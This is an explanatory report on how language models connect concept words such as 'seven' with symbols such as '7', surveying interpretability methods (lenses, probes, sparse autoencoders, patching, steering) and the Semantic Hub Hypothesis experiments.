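# How language models connect a word for a concept with its symbol, and in which layers

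## What does it mean for a model to connect a word with a symbol?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Its training text contains many concepts in more than one written form. The number seven can appear as "seven", "7" or "VII", a smile as the word "smile" or an emoji, and an eye as the word "eye" or a circle in drawing code. In this report, the concept word is the ordinary word for a concept, and a symbol is any other written form of it: a numeral, an operator such as "+", an emoji, a drawing made of characters, drawing code, or the word in another script.

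People who read English know that "seven" and "7" name the same number. A language model may also have an internal link, or connection, between the two, and that connection may sit in particular layers of the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, can partly test this by experiment. The answer depends on what "connection" and "in a layer" mean, and each term has several possible meanings.

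### Nothing in the input links the forms

A model receives text as a sequence of numbers, not letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens (words, parts of words, or a few bytes) and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. The usual way to build the list is byte-pair encoding, which Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025) explain step by step in *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer*. The method starts with the 256 possible bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a body of text, adds that pair to the end of the list, and repeats until the list is long enough. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. According to the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*, GPT-4 has 100,277 and GPT-5 has 200,019. Token counts reported by Willison (2026) suggest that the GPT-6 models still use the GPT-5 tokenizer, though OpenAI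 has not confirmed this.

A token's number depends on how common its string was when the tokenizer was built, not on what the string means. In the GPT-4 tokenizer, as Cook (2025) notes in *The difference between tokens and words*, the number of a printable character is its ASCII code minus 33. That makes "7" token 22, consistent with the 17 for "2" and 19 for "4" that AI Engineer lists. The word "seven" has a different number. "VII" has another, or is split into a few smaller tokens if the string was too rare to get its own number.

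Spacing and capitalization also change how a word is tokenized. The blogger nostalgebraist found in *bpe blues* that in GPT-2 the word "Example" is token 17934 after a space and token 16281 without one. The same post shows that "farther" after a space is a single token, while "Farther" after a space is split into " F", "art" and "her". Consecutive numerals can also have token numbers that are far apart. A reader's comment under *A new class of glitch tokens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists 740 as token 37779 and 741 as token 47572 in GPT-4o's tokenizer.

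The model uses token numbers only as labels, so it makes no difference whether the numbers for "seven" and "7" are close together. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes the equivalent vector, which has a 1 at the token's own place in the vocabulary and a 0 everywhere else. Any two such vectors are at right angles and equally far apart, so "seven" starts exactly as far from "7" as from "carpet". *Medical Concept Normalization in a Low-Resource Setting* (2024) also says that token numbers carry no meaning and that only the vectors a model learns for them do. The model therefore has to learn any connection between the word and the numeral during training.

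### One token's path through the network

The token number of "7" in "7 days" picks out one row of the embedding table, which has a row for every token. In the default GPT-2 configuration from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, each row holds 768 numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, and tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to end up with similar rows. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, gives the example of "cat", whose row is nearer to that of "dog" than to that of "democracy". Part of the connection between "seven" and "7" may therefore exist before the first layer, since "days", "percent" and "years" follow both. But *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) describes the token number, the table row and the vector that the row turns into in context as "three different objects", and a match between two rows does not determine what later layers do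 with them.

The row now enters the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream as a sum. For layer 14 it comes to

h₁₄ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₁₄ + m₁₄)

where h₀ is the embedding, a₁ is what the attention heads of layer 1 add, m₁ is what its feed-forward block adds, and so on up the stack. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Because layers add rather than replace, something that layer 3 writes is still in the sum at layer 14 unless a layer in between happens to cancel it.

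An attention head moves information between positions. It scores how well the current position matches itself and each earlier position, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds a mixture of those positions' contents, weighted accordingly, to the current vector. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It expands the vector, passes it through a nonlinear function and compresses it again. Much of the model's feature transformation and factual recall seems to happen here.

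When a word or symbol spans several tokens, as "Farther" does in GPT-2 and rare characters do in most tokenizers, only attention can combine them. No single embedding represents the whole form, so a symbol split this way cannot match its concept word until at least the first layer has run. A one-token numeral does not have this limit because it has its own embedding.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the last position and multiplies it by a decoding matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. *VISIT* (2023) describes this process for GPT-2 and similar models.

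The default GPT-2 has 12 layers and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has 80, so a layer's number alone doesn't show how deep it is in a model. Layers can be compared across models by relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the total. Layer 14 of 32 is at 44%, closest to layer 5 in GPT-2 and layer 35 in the Llama model. Dividing the layers into thirds makes those below 33% shallow, those above 67% deep, and those in between, including layer 14 of 32, middle.

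Those cuts are a convention. Some experimental evidence supports a division nearer the halfway point. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) compared runs of the same prompt with and without one layer, and measured how much the later layers' contributions to the residual stream changed. Layers in the first half appeared to gather information and build on each other's output, while layers in the second half mostly refined the next-token probabilities using information already in the stream. If that holds generally, it makes sense to look in the first half for where the link between word and symbol forms, but the experiments did not test such pairs.

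### Three meanings of "connection"

A model can connect a word with a symbol in three senses. The first is co-occurrence, which concerns the training text alone. "Seven" and "7" appear side by side, as in a contract that gives a sum in both forms, or they appear among the same neighbouring words. The second is a shared representation, in which the two forms produce similar vectors at some layer of the model or activate the same features. A feature is a direction in the internal vectors that becomes active for an identifiable property or concept. The third is a causal route, in which one form affects the model's output. For example, "seven" in the prompt makes the model write "7" when a user asks for digits, or the model, given "VII", correctly answers that the number is odd.

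Co-occurrence in text does not establish that a model has a shared representation for a word and its symbol. "Seven" appears near the same words as "six" and "eight", so text statistics link number words to one another at least as strongly as they link each word to its numeral. A model could learn separate clusters for number words and numerals and still predict text well.

Evidence also suggests that similar-looking statistics can produce representations of different quality. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined how several kinds of model represent numbers, including transformers, recurrent networks and older word embeddings. All learned periodic features, in which part of a number's vector repeats every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, so that 7 partly resembles 17 and 27. Only some arranged these features so that a linear classifier could identify a number's remainder, for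 instance whether it is odd or even. Text in which words and numbers occur together was one of the signals that could produce this arrangement. The study concerns how models represent numbers rather than whether they match "seven" with "7", so it applies to that pair only by analogy. Still, it suggests that the right text can produce a usable representation but does not guarantee one.

A shared representation also does not show that the model uses it to get from the word to the symbol. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between information that an observer can decode from a network and information that the network's later stages use. They cite language models that encode linguistic properties their task does not require, and work in which a classifier's accuracy did not track how much the decoded information mattered to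 behaviour. For example, "seven" and "7" could both activate a feature for small whole numbers while the model relied on something else to write the digit.

In their survey, Barez and colleagues use "feature" only where changing the feature also changes the related behaviour, so a shared feature in their sense already comes with some causal evidence. Many researchers use the word more loosely. Barez and colleagues also warn that many features found by sparse autoencoders, a common detection tool, may be non-causal or illusory.

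A reliable link from a word to a symbol also doesn't show that a model represents them as one concept. A model can reliably go from "France" to "Paris" without representing the country and the city as one concept, and it could in principle go from "seven" to "7" in the same way, through a memorised association between two quite different vectors. Nor does a causal link between written forms show whether either refers to anything outside text, a question philosophers call the symbol grounding problem.

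### Readable, computed or needed in a layer

A claim that a connection is layer-localised, meaning confined to a limited range of layers, can similarly mean three things. The connection is readable at a layer if a simple classifier can recover it from the vectors there. It is computed at a layer if that layer's heads or feed-forward block write it into the residual stream. It is needed at a layer if the behaviour fails when that layer's vectors or computations are removed or altered.

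A hypothetical 32-layer model illustrates how far apart the three can be. Given the prompt "The digit for seven is", it answers "7".

- At layer 6 (19%) the feed-forward block, working on the position of "seven", writes a direction that stands for the number whatever its written form. The shared representation is computed here. Yet if a researcher switches this block off, the block in layer 9 writes almost the same direction, and the answer survives.
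- At layer 14 (44%) one attention head copies the direction from the position of "seven" to the last position, where the answer will appear. No other head does this job. Switch it off and the model fails, so the connection is needed here.
- At layer 24 (75%) a classifier at the position of "seven" gives its best score, because the layers in between have cleared away traces of spelling that got in its way. The connection is most readable here, ten layers after the model last made use of that position.

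Three research teams could therefore place the same connection in shallow, middle and deep layers respectively, and each be right about what it measured. The backup in layer 9 is a made-up example, but Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which later components partly compensated after researchers disabled attention heads, to a degree that varied with the input. So if disabling a part doesn't break a behaviour, that is weak evidence that the part normally does nothing.

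Readability is the least specific of the three, because the residual stream carries information from earlier layers to later ones. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that a classifier for numbers trained on one layer of a small Llama model could also read numbers from other layers, and that the representation shifted only slightly across layers. If a classifier succeeds at layer 20 of such a model, the information it reads may have been present since the embedding.

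The clearest measured gap between where a classifier can read information and where the model uses it comes from a study of expertise rather than symbols. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) examined how Llama-3.3-70B represents a conversation partner's expertise, which the model had to infer from 28 synthetic dialogues that never stated it. Classifiers at every fourth layer predicted which of four levels of expertise the partner had. Their accuracy peaked at 0.79 at layer 8 of 80 (10%) and fell almost to the chance level of 0.25 by layer 40.

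The next experiment used pairs of dialogues that differed only in one speaker's expertise. It added the difference between their internal vectors at a chosen layer and measured how much of it reached the last layer, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The effect was 0.01 at layer 8, where expertise was easiest to read, 0.86 at layer 36 (45% of the model's depth), and above 0.90 from layer 40. Some rise is expected because a change made at a later layer passes through fewer layers that could weaken it. That does not explain why changes at layer 8 had practically no effect and left the model's most likely next tokens almost unchanged. The experiment covered only one model and a small corpus, and it shows that a layer can influence the outcome, which is weaker than showing that the outcome depends on that layer.

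Written symbols are the main subject here, and images matter only for what they show about depth. Huang and Chang (2025; *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*) studied image models that count objects and found that the models used the count in earlier layers than those where it was easy to read, which complicates any simple rule that reading comes early and use comes late. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors at the objects' positions changed the model's count, although classifiers could barely read a count from them. In the final layer, the count was easy to read, but replacing the vectors no longer had any effect, much as at layer 24 of the invented model.

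In Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text, the layers where a distinction can be read instead overlap with the layers where the model uses it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a classifier working along a single direction could distinguish spatial prompts from logical ones throughout layers 0 to 15, and that intervening along that direction had its largest effect at layer 5. The classifier's results were therefore enough to identify the right range of layers, but not the specific layer where intervening had the most effect.

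## How can researchers detect such a connection?

Classifiers and interventions identified different layers in several of those experiments, so any claim about which layers connect "seven" with "7" depends on the method used. Some methods, such as classifiers, only inspect the vectors that a model produces, while interventions change the vectors and measure the effect on the output. Inspection takes less compute and usually comes first, but it cannot show which information in the vectors the model uses.

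### Comparing the two vectors

The simplest test runs the model on two sentences that differ only in the written form, such as "She waited seven days" and "She waited 7 days". The researcher records the residual stream at the number's position in some layer and computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

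Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose "7" gives (2, 1, 0) and "seven" gives (1, 2, 0). The dot product is 4 and both lengths are √5, so the similarity is 4/5, or 0.8. This score means little without an unrelated pair for comparison. If "carpet" gives (0, 1, 2), its length is also √5 and its dot product with "7" is 1, so the similarity is 0.2. The gap between 0.8 and 0.2 is the evidence of a connection. If "carpet" had also scored 0.8, the first result would only have shown that vectors in this layer tend to point the same way.

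The choice of baseline matters too. "Carpet" scores 0.4 against "seven" but 0.2 against "7", and a similar gap could appear in a real model because "carpet" and "seven" are both spelled-out words. "Carpet" is also an easy baseline to exceed. A stricter test is whether "7" is closer to "seven" than to "six", "eight" or any other number word.

A few unusually large entries can distort the similarity measurement. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes "rogue dimensions", entries that vary far more than the rest. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics of the vectors. If a fourth entry of 10 is added to each toy vector, the similarities become 0.99 and 0.96, although the first three entries are unchanged. A plot of similarity by layer could therefore jump at layer 4 for reasons unrelated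 to meaning. Subtracting the average vector and rescaling each entry by its usual spread removes much of the problem.

Comparing the two forms only at the same layer can also miss a match. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared vectors from image patches with vectors of words in sentences, taking the word vectors from several layers. In one model, most of the nearest matches for patch vectors at layer 0 were word vectors from layer 8. They checked whether rogue dimensions were driving the similarities and found no systematic sign of it. This evidence concerns images, so it applies to written symbols only by analogy. But an emoji split into several byte tokens might well reach a shared representation later than its one-token concept word, and a same-layer comparison would then understate the connection.

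### Decoding a layer into tokens

The logit lens takes the model's final decoding step, with its matrix W_U, and applies it to an earlier layer:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm(h_ℓ) W_U

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and LayerNorm is the rescaling. The final vector is h_ℓ plus the contributions of later layers, which the lens in effect sets to zero. For the prompt "The digit for seven is", a researcher would apply the lens at the last position in each layer and note the first layer where "7" is the top-ranked token.

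The logit lens is less reliable in early layers because it sets the contributions of later layers to zero. Those contributions may average far from zero, and the model can come to rely on them as a constant correction. The way the vectors encode information also changes from layer to layer, while the unembedding matrix W_U fits only the last one. Early layers can therefore hold information that the lens fails to decode. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from the lens before layer 21 of 32. A researcher who relied on it for that model would place every connection at 66% depth or later, even if some formed earlier.

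The lens's output can also mislead. In two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often just the input token in more than half the layers, so finding "seven" at the position of "seven" may only show that the lens has returned the input. The lens is also biased towards some tokens whatever the prompt. This bias was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model. Researchers who find a high score for "7" at layer 10 therefore need to compare it with the score on prompts unrelated to seven.

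Because W_U is trained to predict the next token, the logit lens may return a likely continuation instead of the content of the current position. When Krojer and colleagues showed a model an image containing the word "couch", the logit lens returned "potato" at that patch, while their own method, which looks for the nearest words in context, returned "couch". Across nine combinations of image encoder and language model, the logit lens made fewer than 25% of image patches interpretable in the lower layers, while the nearest-word method made roughly 60 to 85% interpretable in almost all layers. Early layers therefore seemed emptier than they were partly because of the logit lens.

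The tuned lens tries to repair this by training a small correction for each layer:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The matrix A_ℓ converts that layer's arrangement into the one W_U decodes, and the vector b_ℓ approximates the average contribution of the later layers. Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts only A_ℓ and b_ℓ, so that the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. Each layer needs its own correction because the arrangement gradually changes across layers. Belrose and colleagues found that a correction usually worked on neighbouring layers with only a modest loss in performance, and that this loss grew as the layers' statistics diverged. Across the models they tested, the tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted text much better.

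But training the tuned lens to match the model's final answer creates a different problem. Suppose the vector at layer 5 contains "seven" and some trace of the request for a digit, and the model converts "seven" to "7" at layer 14. The correction for layer 5 can learn that such vectors lead to the answer "7", and the tuned lens will then show "7" nine layers before the model makes that conversion. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. In experiments by Krojer and colleagues, it also failed to make image patches more interpretable.

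Some evidence suggests that the tuned lens picks up directions that matter to the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, Belrose and colleagues erased the directions with the most influence on the lens, one at a time, and compared the effect on the lens with the effect on the model's own output. The two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89. This result does not establish that layer 18 created the directions.

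A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, approximates which tokens a vector would make the model more likely to write at some point, not just next. It multiplies h_ℓ by a matrix that records how small changes at layer ℓ affect the final vectors at the same and later positions, averaged over many prompts, and then applies W_U. According to Barez and colleagues, the lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and noisy before that. So if a concept first shows up at 38%, it could already be present in earlier layers where the lens fails to detect it.

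All these lenses return single vocabulary tokens, so they cannot show a whole emoji that is split into bytes. A lens may show the word "smile" at such an emoji's position, but not the whole emoji at the position of "smile".

### Training a probe on one form and testing it on the other

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from a layer's vectors. The linear version is

ŷ = g(W h_ℓ + b)

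where training sets W and b, and g turns the result into a class, such as "odd" or "even". If the training set mixes number words with numerals, a perfect score reveals little about a connection, because the probe may have learned one rule for words and an unrelated rule for numerals.

In the strong test, the researcher trains the probe only on vectors for number words such as "one", "two" and "three", freezes it, and then tests it on vectors for the numerals "1", "2" and "3". Because the probe was not trained on numerals, a good score means that the numerals carry the property along a direction that also works for the words. The reverse test is also useful, since transfer from words to numerals does not guarantee transfer from numerals to words.

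With so few number words, memorisation is a serious risk. A linear probe with thousands of inputs can fit almost any labelling of ten well-separated clusters. One check is a control task, which gives the same examples random labels. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 0.95 on the real labels and 0.90 on random ones has a selectivity of only 0.05, so most of its score could come from memorisation. Researchers can run a better test by training the probe on the words "one" to "six" and testing it on the digits "7", "8" and "9", so that neither the numbers nor their written form appeared in its training data.

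A failed transfer is harder to interpret than a successful one. Suppose a probe trained on number words places odd numbers at +1 and even numbers at −1, with the boundary at 0. Numerals show the same contrast but are shifted by 3, so odd numerals fall at 4 and even ones at 2. The probe then classifies every numeral as odd and scores 50% on a balanced set, which is chance. Subtracting each form's own average before testing raises the score to 100%. Words and numerals share a pattern here but occupy different positions, which is a weaker connection than the test requires without that subtraction. A property may also be encoded in a way that no linear probe can read. A more powerful probe risks the opposite error, because it might compute the property from other information in the vector.

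Even when a probe transfers very well, the model may not use the information the probe detects, since unused information can stay in the residual stream. The probe may also rely on something correlated with the property, such as how often a number appears in text.

Amnesic probing tests for use by removing the probe's direction w from the vector:

h̃ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

Erasing the direction w = (1, 0, 0) from h = (2, 1, 0) leaves (0, 1, 0). If the model can then no longer answer, the removed information probably mattered. If nothing changes, the model may have used a second copy stored elsewhere. Barez and colleagues also warn that erasure can leave part of the property behind or damage a neighbouring one. Either would distort the result.

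### Counting shared features

Cosine similarity gives one number for the whole vector and a probe follows one chosen property. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks the vector into many parts without being told which to look for. Its encoder E turns the vector h_ℓ into a much longer list of feature activations, z, most of them zero. Its decoder D rebuilds the vector from that list. In the standard version, training minimises

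‖h_ℓ − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with z = E(h_ℓ)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity in the list, and λ sets the balance between them. Another common design keeps a fixed number of features active, often between 32 and 150.

The overlap between two sets of active features, A and B, is their Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap between two sets of active features is the number of features that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in at least one. Suppose "7" activates features 12, 40, 77 and 301, and "seven" activates 12, 40, 77 and 588. They share three of the five distinct features, so the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6.

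Like cosine similarity, the Jaccard score needs a baseline. Suppose "carpet", placed in the same sentence, activates features 12, 40, 95 and 210. Its overlap with "7" is 2/6, about 0.33. The shared features, 12 and 40, therefore appear to respond to grammar or position, which leaves only feature 77 as a candidate for the concept. If 77 is also active for "six", it represents numbers in general rather than seven. The Jaccard score also ignores activation strength, so a barely active feature counts as much as a dominant one.

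Features are less stable than such a list suggests. Barez and colleagues describe *absorption*, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For instance, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a feature for "short" has absorbed its direction. Similarly, a feature for small numbers could activate on "seven" but not on "7", which would lower the overlap even though the model's own vectors had not changed. A larger autoencoder may also split one feature into several, perhaps with separate features for the word and the numeral. In addition, two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts often have fewer than half their features in common. An overlap between word and symbol is therefore more convincing if it appears across several random starts and autoencoder sizes.

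A sparse autoencoder is usually trained on a single layer, so researchers can locate the connection only among the layers they sampled. If a team has autoencoders for layers 8, 16 and 24 of a 32-layer model and finds the highest overlap at layer 16, the true peak could be at layer 13 or 20, or even outside the sampled range. Feature numbers also do not carry over between layers, so feature 77 at layer 8 has no special relation to feature 77 at layer 16. Crosscoders, which learn one set of features for several layers together, can follow a feature through the network, but they require much more computation.

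### Changing the vectors and measuring the output

Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run with the value from another. A researcher might use "The digit for seven is" as the clean prompt and "The digit for four is" as the corrupted one. The model runs on both while the researcher saves its internal vectors. It then runs on the corrupted prompt again, this time with one vector copied in from the clean run. The measure M can be the score for "7" minus the score for "4", and the share of the clean behaviour that returns is

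recovery = (M_patched − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted)

If M is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 after the patch, recovery is 4.5/6, or 0.75. The ratio is unreliable when the two prompts give nearly the same score, because the denominator is then close to zero. It can also fall below 0 or rise above 1.

The direction of the copy changes what the experiment tests. Copying values from the clean run into the corrupted one, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls "denoising", shows which values are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction, or "noising", shows which values are necessary to maintain it. If two components do the same job, denoising either one may restore the answer, even though noising them one at a time shows that neither is necessary. Sufficiency also depends on the pair of prompts. Both prompts here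 ask for a digit, so the experiment would not identify the parts of the model that handle that request.

The result of a patch depends on what the researcher replaces. Copying the whole residual vector at the number's position before the first layer has the same effect as typing "seven" in place of "four", so it restores the answer. It is more informative to find the layer where such a patch stops working, because by then attention has carried the necessary information to other positions. To find the layer that computes the connection, the researcher has to replace the output of one attention head or one feed-forward block and leave the rest of the stream unchanged. Path patching is more specific and changes only what one component passes to another.

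Patching can also test the connection between the two forms directly. A model should continue the list "one, two; four, five; three," with "four" and the list "1, 2; 4, 5; 7," with "8". Researchers can copy the vector at "7" in the second list into the position of "three" in the first.

- If the output becomes "eight", the number has crossed over while the rest of the list still determines the written form.
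- If it becomes "8", the numeral's form has probably come across too.
- If it stays "four", the later layers did not use the copied vector as a replacement for the word.

If researchers patch in the numeral's vector at the lowest layers, an output of "eight" would show only that the model can handle a stray numeral. They can usefully compare this patch with one that takes the vector for "seven" from an all-words list. If the numeral's vector works at least as well as the word's at some middle layer, the layers above can use either form.

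A failed patch is also ambiguous. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives several reasons why a patch can mislead: the copied value may not fit its new context, several circuits may do the same job, or the behaviour may depend on a pattern spread across a larger space. It recommends running control patches from unrelated states, testing on prompts not used in the original search, and doing removal experiments alongside the patches.

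When a symbol and its concept word take different numbers of tokens, the positions in the two inputs don't line up. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) copies only the positions that both inputs have, counting from the start, which works badly if the symbol comes early and shifts everything after it. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had to use rules of thumb to compare sentences of different token lengths across languages.

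Removing a component, also called ablation, tests more directly whether the model needs it. The researcher replaces its output with zeros, with its average output, or with its output on some other prompt. One score for the result is

necessity = 1 − (performance after removal / original performance)

Suppose a model converts number words to digits correctly 90% of the time, but only 18% of the time after researchers disable one attention head. The head's necessity is 1 − 0.18/0.90, or 0.8. Disabling a random head should reduce accuracy far less. Researchers should also test other abilities. If the model can no longer copy names either, the head probably does general copying rather than specifically linking words to numerals. To test whether the chosen parts are sufficient, researchers disable everything else and measure how much performance remains.

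Replacing an output with zeros is the crudest option, because the later layers may never have received an all-zero output in training, which may cause some of the damage. An average or a value from another prompt is usually less disruptive. Backup components remain a problem with any replacement. Researchers can expose suspected backups by removing them together, but each further removal makes general damage more likely.

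Steering adds a direction instead of taking something away:

h̃_ℓ = h_ℓ + αv

A researcher could build v for "seven" by averaging the vectors from sentences with that word and subtracting the average from sentences with other number words. The researcher then adds v, with its strength set by the number α, while the model answers a question that calls for a digit. If "7" becomes more likely and the other digits do not, a vector built entirely from words has influenced the choice of symbol. The corresponding vector for "four" should make "4" more likely, and a random vector of the same length should do neither.

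Successful steering provides limited causal evidence. The layers after ℓ may translate the word into the numeral, so steering can succeed even if the two forms do not share a representation at ℓ. It also does not show that the model normally makes the connection this way. A large α can push the vectors outside their usual range and produce broken text, so Schut and colleagues counted steering as successful only if the target word appeared without the sentence becoming incoherent or stuttering. A direction may also fail on other prompts or work through an unintended path. Because the added vector stays in the residual stream, the layer where steering works best need not be the layer that normally computes the connection.

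The table sets out what each method can establish about a connection in a given layer.

| Method | Readable there? | Computed there? | Needed there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Yes, if the pair clearly beats unrelated and closely related pairs | A sudden rise between layers is only a hint | No |
| Logit lens | Yes, for single tokens; an empty early layer proves little | A hint, if applied to one component's output | No |
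| Tuned lens | Yes, but it may show an answer before the model computes it | No | No |
| Probe trained on one form, tested on the other | Yes; this is the strongest test of readability | A sudden rise is only a hint | Only if removing the probe's direction breaks the behaviour |
| Sparse autoencoder and Jaccard overlap | Yes, in the sampled layers | No | Only if removing the shared features breaks the behaviour |
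| Patching, clean into corrupted | Indirectly: later layers can use the copied value | Yes, if patching one component's output restores the behaviour | No; it tests sufficiency |
| Patching, corrupted into clean | No | Supporting evidence, if limited to one component | Yes, though backups can hide the need |
| Component removal | No | Supporting evidence, alongside a patch that restores the behaviour | Yes, with the same risk from backups |
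| Steering | No | No | No; it shows that the direction can influence the output |

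## Do numerals and operators share representations with the words for them?

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that numerals and operators share representations with the words for them, as part of a broader claim about language models. The claim is that a model maps different kinds of input, such as English, Chinese, arithmetic and code, into one shared space in its intermediate layers, where inputs with the same meaning lie close together, rather than keeping a separate region for each kind. The early layers would map the input into this space, the middle layers would compute there, and the final layers would turn the result into the written form that the context requires. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a hub in the brain's anterior temporal lobe combines information about meaning from the different senses.

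If symbols and words share a representation space, the vector for "5+3" should be closer to the vector for "five plus three" than to the vector for an unrelated expression. Wu and colleagues tested this by measuring cosine similarity between inputs. They also expected vectors in the shared space to resemble those for the kind of text that dominates the training data. In a model trained mostly on English, vectors in the middle layers should then be similar to the output vectors of English words, even if the input and output are both Chinese or both digits. They used the logit lens to look for these English words.

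They first compared languages by running 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences through four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Translations had more similar vectors than mismatched sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. They then applied the logit lens to Llama-3 as it continued 1,000 pieces of Chinese text. In the early layers, neither the next Chinese word nor its English translation scored above chance. After layer 17 of 32, and until layer 31, the English word scored higher than the Chinese one. The pattern reversed in Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, where English input produced Chinese-like representations in the intermediate layers. BLOOM, which has a more balanced training mix, had no dominant language in its intermediate layers, though translations still had similar vectors. So the English words in the middle of Llama-3 probably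 reflect its training data, and a shared space can exist without them.

### "5+3" and "five plus three", layer by layer

For arithmetic, Wu and colleagues took equations such as "8=5+3", along with multiplications of the same shape. They wrote each right-hand side in English words and compared every numeric version with every English version at each layer. The pairs fell into three groups:

- 1,123 exact translations, such as "5+3" and "five plus three"
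- 13,293 other pairs with the same value, such as "5+3" and "two plus six"
- about 1.25 million pairs with different values

Exact translations had high similarity, but this is weak evidence by itself. The embeddings of a numeral and its word are already close before the first layer, so averaging the embeddings in each expression would also give a high similarity score.

Pairs such as "5+3" and "two plus six" are more interesting because they have no number in common. Their vectors were also more alike than those of expressions with different values, which suggests that the vectors contain information about the result, 8. But the similarity could have simpler explanations. Wu and colleagues' definition of the same-value group could include "three plus five", which has the same numbers as "5+3" in another order. Expressions with the same value also tend to contain numbers of similar size,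 and small numbers may have similar vectors whatever they add up to.

Wu and colleagues subtracted the similarity of non-matching pairs from that of exact translations. The difference was clear in the early-middle layers, then gradually shrank to almost nothing. That fits the hypothesis, since the last layers have to prepare output in one particular written form.

They applied a stricter control in an experiment that paired sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with logical formulas that mark who sold, who received and what changed hands. For 2,233 sentences, they swapped the two names in the formula, so it contained the same words but described the wrong sale. The correct formula's vector was still closer to the sentence's vector in the models they tested, except BLOOM, which did little better than chance. The arithmetic experiment could not include this control because addition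 and multiplication give the same result in either order. Subtraction would allow it, because "9-4" should be closer to "nine minus four" than to "four minus nine".

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues tested whether "three" appears in a model's intermediate layers before the model completes "8=5+" with "3". They projected the vectors for 100 such prompts onto a two-dimensional plot fitted to the output vectors of ten number words and ten numerals. From layer to layer, the vectors passed through the area of the number words before the model produced a numeral. The plot may exaggerate this effect, because it keeps only directions that distinguish number tokens and discards everything else.

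The logit lens gave a more modest result. "Three" and "3" had similar log probabilities until around layer 25 of 32 (78% of the way through the model), after which the numeral dominated. In the Chinese experiment, English was clearly ahead for many layers, but here the word only matched the numeral. The lens is unreliable in early layers, so equal scores there may mean only that it detects neither.

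### English words behind the code

Wu and colleagues found a similar sequence in programming code. They applied the logit lens to Llama-2 right after each comma in Python lists such as [1.0, 2.0, 3.0]. Across 6,923 commas, the word "and" scored higher in the middle layers than "or", "not" and the token that came next in the code. In the final layers, that next token scored higher than "and".

This is how an English list would continue, but "and" is a prediction of what follows the comma, so the result does not show that the two share a representation. "And" also often follows a comma in English text, so the middle layers may reflect that pattern without linking Python lists to English ones.

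Function arguments come closer to a pairing of word and symbol. The Python function "range" takes arguments named "start", "end" and "step", but a programmer writes only their values, as in "range(0, n)". For 540 arguments from real function calls, Llama-2's vectors were closer to the argument's name in the early to middle layers and reached the expression itself only in the final layers. This relation is weaker than the one between "seven" and "7", which name the same thing everywhere, because "end" describes the role of "n" only in this call, and "n" can have a different role elsewhere.

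### Changing an equation with English words

To test whether the shared space affects the output, Wu and colleagues steered the models with English words. For "4=1+3", they took the model's vector at the end of an English prompt that calls for "three", such as "Eight equals to five plus", and subtracted the corresponding one for "two". At the "+", they used this difference to push the model from "3" towards "2". They counted a trial as successful only if the model wrote "2" and then made the equation correct, giving "4=1+2+1". At the best steering strengths, this worked in more than 90% of 846 additions.

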